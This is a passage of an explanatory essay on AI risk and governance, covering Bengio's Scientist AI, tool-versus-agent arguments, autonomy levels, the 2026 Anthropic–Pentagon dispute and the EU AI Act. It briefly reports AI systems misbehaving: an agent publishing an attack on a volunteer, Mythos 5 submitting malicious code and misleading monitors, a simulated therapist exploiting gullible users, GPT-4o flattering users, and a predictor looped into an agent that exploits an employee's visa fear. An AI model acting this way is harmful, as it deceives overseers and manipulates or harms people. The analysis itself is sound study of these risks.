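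overall speed-up = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/s)

If s is 10, the whole system becomes about 1.8 times faster, and it can never be more than twice as fast, however large s gets. A competitor who removes the person has no such limit. Even without competitors, MJ Rathbun's operator didn't want to be asked.

Branwen also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. An agent can always decline to act, so at worst it should match a tool. But this assumes that the agent learns when not to act, which Claude Mythos 5 evidently had not when it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. The short post *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool asked for the best plan may recommend putting itself in charge, since it is probably the most capable resource its owner has. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, because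 the advice might be correct.

### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio's proposal separates understanding from action more thoroughly than Karnofsky's. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide their Scientist AI into two parts. A *world model* proposes theories about what causes what, and gives each one a weight based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. An *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

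probability of an answer = sum of (weight of each theory × probability of the answer if that theory is true)

Suppose a manager asks whether an employee who has started leaving work early will resign by June. With invented numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of resigning if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is going to job interviews | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
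| She is caring for a sick parent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| She is taking an evening class | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The answer is 38%. Ordinary training can lead a model to settle on one of several good explanations, so it might pick the interviews and answer 60%. Averaging is meant to prevent this overconfidence, which is especially dangerous when a model judges people. MJ Rathbun offered a single theory about Scott Shambaugh, that he was insecure, and stated it as fact.

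Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer must make the data 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more probable to end up with the same weight as the shorter one. Bengio and his co-authors expect this preference for simple theories to count against theories that contain hidden goals, because the goals would take extra bits to describe, but they say this needs more research.

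A language model learns to continue what people write, and may imitate their goals as well as their language. Scientist AI would instead record that somebody made a claim and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. ELIZA dropped "he says" from the young woman's remark about being depressed, but Scientist AI would keep those words and estimate how likely it was that she was depressed.

Bengio and colleagues use "non-agentic" to mean that the system lacks part of what makes an agent dangerous. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (roughly, access) and goal-directedness. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it could only output probabilities, would keep no memory between questions, and would have no preference about what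 happened afterwards. In terms of the threat formula, the aim is high capability with little access and no propensity to harm.

### What LawZero has published

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported the launch in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) says philanthropists provided $40 million.

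*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026), LawZero's most detailed publication, gives a mathematical argument for the predictor's safety. It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that training must never reward the system for what happens after people receive its answers. This would remove the incentive that led Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist to exploit gullible users for their approval. A system trained this way could still learn to recognise gullible people, but it would gain nothing by treating them worse.

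Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible untrained predictors were sorted into groups with similar amounts of error, R would be the highest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training could multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a million and C were 100 (both invented numbers), the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

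Bengio and his co-authors argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, such as repeatedly rating dangerous actions as safe. They expect C to be small because nothing in training favours predictors that make such errors. They have not measured either number, so the theorem does not yet give a numerical probability for any system. It also concerns harm from a pattern of wrong answers, so it does not cover harm from a single correct answer, such as giving a violent man his former wife's address.

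The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method. LawZero has also published a non-technical overview and some experiments on existing language models, including one in which models could identify the sentence at which researchers had disturbed their internal activity. In November 2026 Be Giant described Scientist AI as something researchers were still building. Nobody has reported putting a finished version through a blackmail test like Anthropic's. The newer Claude models therefore remain better evidence that an AI can find a weak point without exploiting it, despite the doubts about whether they recognised the test.

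### Using Scientist AI to check other systems

Even if companies keep building agents, they could use Scientist AI to check what those agents are about to do. Bengio and colleagues call this a guardrail. Suppose an agent wants to publish an article about a volunteer who rejected its code:

1. The agent submits the article for checking before it goes online.
2. Scientist AI considers the plausible meanings of a rule such as "do not harm people". Harm might include damage to a reputation, or only physical injury.
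3. It estimates the probability that publishing the article would break the rule under at least one plausible meaning.
4. If the probability is above a limit that people have chosen, the system blocks the article.

A check like this has to understand people, because it would not block an accusation of prejudice unless it could predict how readers would react. Bengio and his co-authors say the guardrail should be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so in this design a better understanding of people makes the whole system safer.

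Separating claims from facts could also help when an AI's reasoning misleads monitors, as Mythos 5's could. Scientist AI would record only that Mythos 5 had *written* that the maintainer was fictional, then estimate from all the evidence whether this was true. Its estimate might still be wrong, but it would not start by assuming that the attacker's claim was true.

In the short term, Bengio and his co-authors plan to adapt existing language models for this job, though they concede that such models are not perfectly reliable.

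### People can misuse accurate answers

An honest predictor might be more useful to a blackmailer than today's agents. Almost every volunteer who checked an AI-made dossier found a mistake in it. If a predictor attached a well-calibrated probability to each claim, the blackmailer could tell which secrets were reliable enough to use.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use Scientist AI to design weapons or tailor propaganda. They propose using a second copy of the system to estimate the harm an answer could do, and withholding the answer if the risk is too high. They add that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international agreements.

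The second copy could stop a man who openly asks how to frighten his former wife. It would be less likely to stop one who asks which schools are near a certain park, then which of them have a uniform like the one in a photograph. The predictor's lack of memory, which is meant to prevent hidden long-term plans, makes this worse because it receives each question without the earlier ones. The surrounding software could supply the earlier questions, but then somebody would have to store everything users asked.

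### A short program can turn a predictor into an agent

A program can supply the goal and the memory that the predictor lacks. Suppose a company wants an employee to accept a pay cut. The program could work like this:

1. It asks the predictor which of several messages is most likely to make her accept.
2. It sends her that message.
3. It adds her reply to the next question.
4. It repeats these steps until she accepts.

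If she is afraid of losing her work visa, the predictor may correctly give the highest probability to a message that mentions the visa. The predictor doesn't prefer that she accept or wish to frighten her, but the combined system has a goal, and it has found and used her weak point. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a multi-step agent with just two lines of code, a loop that carries out the next step as long as the model decides to continue.

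Bengio and colleagues describe the same danger and warn that asking the system for plans could bring back some of the risks of goal-seeking AI. They propose putting any goals in separate code that people can read, and having the guardrail check every action. If the goal were "get her to accept the pay cut", an inspector could at least find it in the code. This would be a real improvement on MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own personality file.

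The protection lasts only as long as the guardrail stays in place. A company that kept the predictor on its own servers could check every question, but anyone with a copy of the predictor could write the loop and leave out the check. The 2026 safety argument does not cover agents built on the predictor. LawZero says in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that it is now researching "agentic extensions", as one would expect from Branwen's argument.

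### Predictions can change what they predict

Even if nobody misuses a predictor, publishing an accurate forecast can affect people. Imagine that a regulator publishes a forecast of the chance of a bank run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is under 50%, most people stay calm and the chance of a run is 10%. If it is 50% or higher, people panic and the chance is 90%.

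| Published forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Yes |
| 30% | 10% | No |
| 60% | 90% | No |
| 90% | 90% | Yes |

A forecast q is accurate here if it satisfies this condition:

q = chance of a run if the regulator publishes q

Forecasts of 10% and 90% both satisfy the condition. A common way to score forecasts is to square the difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, so lower scores are better. An accurate forecast p has an average score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both forecasts. The scores therefore also give no reason to publish one rather than the other.

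If panic in this example raised the chance of a run to 95%, an accurate alarming forecast would score 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A system rewarded for its score after publication would get a better score by causing the run, because the panic makes the outcome easier to predict. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove that reward, but the regulator still has to choose between two accurate forecasts.

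In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the system a hypothetical question, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody saw the forecast. That question has one answer, so the system can't choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. But suppose the answer is 20%, and people stay calm once the regulator publishes it. The true chance then falls to 10%, so the published figure is too high.

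In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues instead have the predictor estimate the effects of publishing each forecast, and leave the choice between consistent forecasts to separate code whose rules people have checked. A rule that favoured fewer bank runs would select 10%. Sometimes no forecast is consistent. For example, if a high forecast led the central bank to rescue the bank in time, the chance of a run might be 90% after a forecast under 50% and 10% after any other. The best forecast would then be about 50%, still about 40 percentage points out. The code could publish that figure as the closest available, or the system could publish nothing.

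Forecasts about individuals can work in the same way. A manager who reads that an employee has a 38% chance of resigning may promote somebody else, and the employee may then resign because of it. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that Google Maps also changes the traffic it is predicting, because drivers follow its directions. Google Maps was Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, yet it has effects that none of its users intended.

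Someone has to decide which effects of a forecast are acceptable, and the forecast's accuracy doesn't settle that. LawZero's design puts the preference for avoiding a bank run in rules outside the predictor, where people can read and dispute them. Any system that publishes Scientist AI's forecasts would need some goals, even if Scientist AI has none.

### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, focus on how much control people give up. They sort systems into five levels:

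| System | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to give it |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed AI products, surveys, news reports and research, and concluded that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. One reason is that mistakes compound. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Another is that a stranger who hijacks an agent can use whatever access its owner gave it, for instance to steal confidential files. They oppose building fully autonomous agents and prefer systems that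 keep some human control.

They base their conclusion on many examples and did not measure how much harm systems at each level had done. MJ Rathbun fits the conclusion well, because the agent could publish an article without asking anyone. GPT-4o's flattery fits less well, because a chatbot that only answers messages has little autonomy, yet it encouraged bad decisions among a very large number of users. Greater autonomy gives a system more ways to do harm, but a system with little autonomy can still do a lot of damage if enough people listen to it.

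The levels also describe the whole system, not just the model inside it. Scientist AI would be a simple processor when it answered a question, but the same predictor would become part of a multi-step agent once somebody added the loop. A regulator who inspected only the predictor could not tell which of the two systems it belonged to.

Keeping a person in control also requires that person to pay attention. Branwen cites signs that work pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve actions without scrutiny. An office worker who has to approve 500 messages a day will probably stop reading them. Asking for approval only before serious actions, such as publishing an article about a named person, might work better because the worker would have time to read the article.

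## What governments treat as the danger: the Pentagon dispute and the EU AI Act

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over who should decide what an AI system may do and when it needs a person's approval. The Pentagon saw the company as the danger, because a supplier's restrictions might make a military system fail when soldiers need it. Anthropic saw the danger in particular uses of AI, including mass surveillance of Americans. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and also puts duties on companies whose models are very capable, however those models are used.

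### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed.

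On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Hegseth said that if the company refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

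The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. He made the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

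Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the appeals court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

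Meanwhile, the Pentagon found other suppliers. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies whose technology the department would put on classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that some of them were still settling the details when the Pentagon announced the agreements on 1 May. Michael said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by September the department was close to moving all of its classified AI work off Claude.

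Lin permanently struck down the first designation on 27 August. The appeals court upheld the second on 25 September, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, because since 2018 it has reversed several panel rulings that favoured the government.

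### Two courts disagree about motive

The Pentagon's reasons came mostly from a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited the company's hostility in the press and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

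This worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal that only irritates a health official could get a soldier killed if it happened during a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position, adds that a vendor creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

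But there was little evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it, and cannot see what the Pentagon types. The ban on mass surveillance was contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public.

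The appeals court reached the opposite result under a more broadly worded law.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a hostile motive matter? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| Result | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |

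Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The judges accepted that the company might have noble intentions. They also considered it irrelevant that Anthropic cannot alter a model already in use, because the company shapes each new version and the Pentagon cannot keep running old ones for ever.

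In Singer's formula, Lin required evidence of hostile intent, while the majority required only capability and access. Dropping intent makes the category very wide. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, a reading that would exclude a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

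Unpredictability cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes two of the judges at the May hearing, who called the model "unpredictable" and a "fundamental black box". Both descriptions also fit the language models of the suppliers that the Pentagon had just approved. The majority said that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term, so the threat in this case was a supplier that might withhold its product. Claude's ability to read people was not part of that threat, though the Pentagon might want to use it.

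### Does AI make lawfully bought data more dangerous?

Anthropic's argument against mass surveillance begins with a gap in American law. The police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records, but a government agency can often buy similar records from a data broker. Brokers also sell records of people's web browsing and associations. Amodei wrote that AI can turn such "scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale.

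The legal part of this claim is well supported. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* confirms that few laws limit what the government can do with commercially available data. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, make the same case in a brief supporting Anthropic, which they filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argue that no statute stops agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, and that intelligence agencies interpret the Constitution's protection of that data narrowly.

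Suppose a broker sells a month of location records without names. One phone spends every night at the same house and every weekday at a primary school, so its owner is probably a teacher who lives in that house. Simple software could work this out long before language models existed. A language model becomes useful when the agency also buys the teacher's browsing records and wants to interpret everything together. The model could infer that she is seeing a cancer specialist, has fallen out with her head teacher and attends union meetings.

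American surveillance law mostly regulates observation, meaning how an agency obtains its data. It regulates analysis, meaning what the agency works out from lawfully obtained data, much less. This was tolerable while analysis took so much labour that agencies had to choose whom to examine. AI weakens that limit, as it weakens practical obscurity, by reducing the labour needed for analysis that agencies could already do. This is why Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up is plausible.

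Anthropic also made an argument to the Pentagon about Claude's reliability. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This is a claim about how Claude tends to behave, and the court's order describes no test that measured it.

Anthropic's position is awkward because the company supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A teacher in Lyon leaves the same kind of data as a teacher in Ohio, and Claude could analyse either. Anthropic can defend treating domestic surveillance differently on democratic grounds, since a government that watches its own citizens can use what it learns against its opponents at the next election. But that defence depends on who holds power over whom, not on the danger of the analysis itself.

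The Pentagon's supporters reply that Congress should close any gap in the law. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that it was "completely reasonable" for the Pentagon to want full control within the law, though he thought the lack of clear rules had caused distrust. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment was unhappy with either side writing the rules. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the dispute had more to do with personalities and politics than policy.

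OpenAI's experience partly supports Horowitz. Its first agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit surveillance using bought data, according to Axios. After criticism, Sam Altman said OpenAI had added a clause against deliberately monitoring Americans, including with data bought from brokers. If so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI similar to one it had punished another supplier for demanding.

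### Power that nobody uses

In late February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. If that was true and remained true, the intent would be zero. Because the threat formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat would also be zero, and Anthropic would have risked its business over a threat that didn't exist.

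The philosopher Philip Pettit would reject that conclusion. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people can be unfree even when nobody interferes with them. On his definition, one party dominates another to the extent that three things are true:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces it to take account of the interests and opinions of those affected.
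3. The interference would affect choices that the other party is in a position to make.

Pettit's central example is a slave whose kindly master never beats him or gives him an unwelcome order. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he does as he likes only with the master's permission and has to keep the master in a good mood. Under an account of freedom as the absence of interference, the slave would count as free, so Pettit rejects that account.

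The historian Quentin Skinner, who holds a similar view of liberty, applied it to surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. He said that someone's power to read his emails violated his liberty even if that person never read them. Posner thought a computer could search messages harmlessly, but he considered only what happened to each message, not the power an official had to open it.

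What an agency learns from reading an email can quickly lead to interference in Pettit's sense, though the reading itself is not yet interference. The ACLU and CDT brief cites an Associated Press report that the US Border Patrol monitors drivers and detains people whose travel patterns look suspicious. A driver who knows this may avoid a legal route even on days when nobody is watching the road.

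Two other philosophers, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think probability can explain all of this. They argue that the more likely interference is, the less free a person is, so a master who will almost certainly leave the slave alone takes away very little freedom. Pettit answers that this would let slaves gain freedom by flattering their masters. Carter and Kramer reply that a slave who has to flatter has already lost the option of speaking his mind and still being left alone, which they also count as a loss of freedom.

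The two accounts therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both explain the driver who takes another road. They disagree only when the holder of the power would never use it, however people behaved, and only Pettit thinks people are wronged in that case. His view is the best argument in the dispute for thinking that a capacity matters before anyone has a bad intention. It also requires accepting that people can be wronged by something that changes nothing they will ever experience, which many readers will find hard to believe.

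### The state, the company or the system?

Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military, which amounts to an accusation of domination. If soldiers depend on Claude and the company can withdraw it at will, the company has power over them. This accusation is hard to defend, because Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, the Pentagon tested each version before using it, and Amodei offered to help with a move to another supplier. The eight agreements in May then made the Pentagon less dependent on any single company, so it had little need to please any one supplier.

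A citizen who dislikes how the government uses her location data cannot switch governments the way the Pentagon can switch to one of eight competing suppliers, and she will probably never learn that an agency bought the data. If the law allows the purchase and the contract allows every lawful use, an official can decide to examine her life without asking a judge. Her position fits Pettit's definition much better than the Pentagon's does.

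The state also has power over companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's petition, in which the company says that the appeals ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic is a party to the case, but there is some evidence for its description. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. The government had not designated any of these firms, but its one use of the power was already making them cautious, as Pettit would predict.

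It is harder to describe the AI system itself as a master. For Pettit, only an agent that could choose to interfere can dominate. He accepts that organisations can be agents, so in principle an agent need not be biological, and a system that scores well on Chai and Railton's seven capacities might qualify. But it would also need access to some means of interfering. Claude on a Pentagon server answered the people who queried it and, on the evidence before Lin, had no independent power over any citizen. MJ Rathbun came closer, because it could publish an attack on a stranger without asking anyone, but its operator could have stopped it at any time and had chosen not to pay attention.

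### Checks on the holder

In Pettit's theory, power is arbitrary only when nothing controls it, so the theory is not an objection to AI as such. A tax inspector can take a fifth of your income without dominating you if the law limits the inspector, a court will hear your appeal and voters can replace the government that wrote the law. A family doctor knows your weak points, but you can change doctors, and a regulator can end the career of one who misuses what patients say.

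Pettit offers no formula, but a toy version shows how his concern differs from Singer's:

uncontrolled power = capability × access × (1 − control)

In an example with invented numbers, a system has capability 8 and full access (1), and the people directing it are known to have no bad intentions. Singer's formula therefore gives a threat of 0. With no control over those people, the uncontrolled power is 8 × 1 × (1 − 0) = 8. If warrants, audits and courts provide control of 0.75, it falls to 8 × 1 × (1 − 0.75) = 2. The system reads people equally well in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the checks.

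This counts against Anthropic's solution as well as the Pentagon's. A contract clause protects Americans only as long as Anthropic insists on it, and they have no vote on whether it does. Even if the company has treated them well so far, they would be depending on its goodwill instead of the state's. On Pettit's view, a law requiring a warrant for bought data would be a better check, because the people it protects have some control over it and a judge can enforce it.

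Voters can check a government's use of AI only if they know about it. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised the possibility of misuse under the eight agreements and the question of what Congress and the public learn about how the military uses these tools. AI may also remove an informal check. Compiling a million dossiers by hand would take thousands of investigators, any of whom might refuse, or tell a journalist, as Snowden did. If a few officials could do the same work with a capable model, fewer people would be in a position to refuse or expose it.

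### The uses that the EU bans

The EU's AI Act would not have settled the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon even if both had been European, because Article 2 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For most other purposes, Article 5 has since February 2025 banned certain practices, including several that involve observing and judging people. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

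| Practice | What the ban covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Ordinary persuasion |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Taking advantage of age, disability or a social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way | Weak points of other kinds, such as a secret affair |
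| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Software that helps people assess verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as a face or voice | Medical and safety purposes |

Each ban depends on what somebody does with the system. Under the EU AI Act, a police force may not use a model to predict that a man will become a burglar just because he is impulsive and unemployed. It may use software to help a detective who already has the man's fingerprints from a burglary, even if that software is just as good at analysing people.

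The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation doesn't always require a hostile motive, because it covers techniques whose objective *or effect* is to distort behaviour. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission recognised that a system might learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, even if its developer didn't intend it to. Something close to this happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist. A regulator would still have to show that the technique caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, which would be difficult for a chatbot that slightly influences a great many people.

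The AI Act's ban on inferring workers' emotions covers only inferences from biometric data. An employer may not use a webcam to infer from a worker's face that she is miserable, but the ban doesn't apply if a language model infers this from the wording of her emails. The people who drafted the ban were mostly thinking of cameras and microphones, whereas chatbots are good at inferring things from text. Data protection law and the Act's separate rules for AI that monitors employees might still apply.

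Negotiators kept this approach when they changed the Act in 2026. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay and to a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to another harmful practice and does not restrict image generation in general.

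### Duties that come with capability

Article 51 works differently. A general-purpose model counts as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs. A common estimate of the number is:

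training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer would have to notify the Commission, but could argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

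As a result, the developer has to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply without proof that the model has hurt anyone or that its developer means harm. To that extent, European law treats capability as a reason for concern, but it responds with an investigation and leaves the model on the market.

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model can exploit people. Llama-3-8B, the model in the simulated therapist experiment, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This took roughly 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a fourteenth of the EU AI Act's threshold, yet the model learned to single out vulnerable users. In the British persuasion trial, too, post-training could matter more than size. The threshold is easy to measure and catches the largest models early, which is useful for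 risks that depend on general ability, but manipulation depends at least as much on what the developer rewards.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly makes up for this. It is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties, and it tells developers to consider three sources of risk separately. The first is the model's capabilities, such as the ability to persuade or deceive. The second is its propensities, such as a tendency to pursue goals in harmful ways or to resist correction. The third is its affordances, meaning circumstances such as the tools it can use, the amount of human oversight and the number of users.

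When GPT-4o was flattering people, its capabilities had barely changed, but its propensity to agree had increased, and its enormous number of users made the increase dangerous. An assessment of capability alone would have missed most of the problem. The code also names "harmful manipulation" as one of four risks that every signatory must assess if its model has systemic risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The definition covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among important decision-makers, and mentions personalised targeting.

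### OpenAI and Google disagree about persuasion

AI companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and autonomy. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasive writing slightly above the threshold for medium risk. The second version, in April 2025, dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI now limited the list to capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for users, such as a ban on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

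Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. A model that reaches such a level is supposed to undergo a safety review before release.

OpenAI's approach resembles Article 5 because it applies only after somebody does something forbidden, while Google's resembles Article 51 because it involves checking for a dangerous ability in advance. OpenAI reasonably argued that persuasion rarely causes sudden mass harm and that a company can watch for campaigns and shut them down, but such monitoring works only on the company's own service and only if there is a campaign to detect. Ten days after the new framework appeared, OpenAI released the update that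 made GPT-4o flatter its users. No propagandist was involved, so rules against propaganda could not have helped, and a test of persuasive ability might also have missed the problem.

Later results have strengthened the case for testing. In 2026, AI models shifted opinions more than elite human debaters did, although much of the effect faded within months. OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which obliges it to assess harmful manipulation for its most capable models in Europe, even if its own framework does not.
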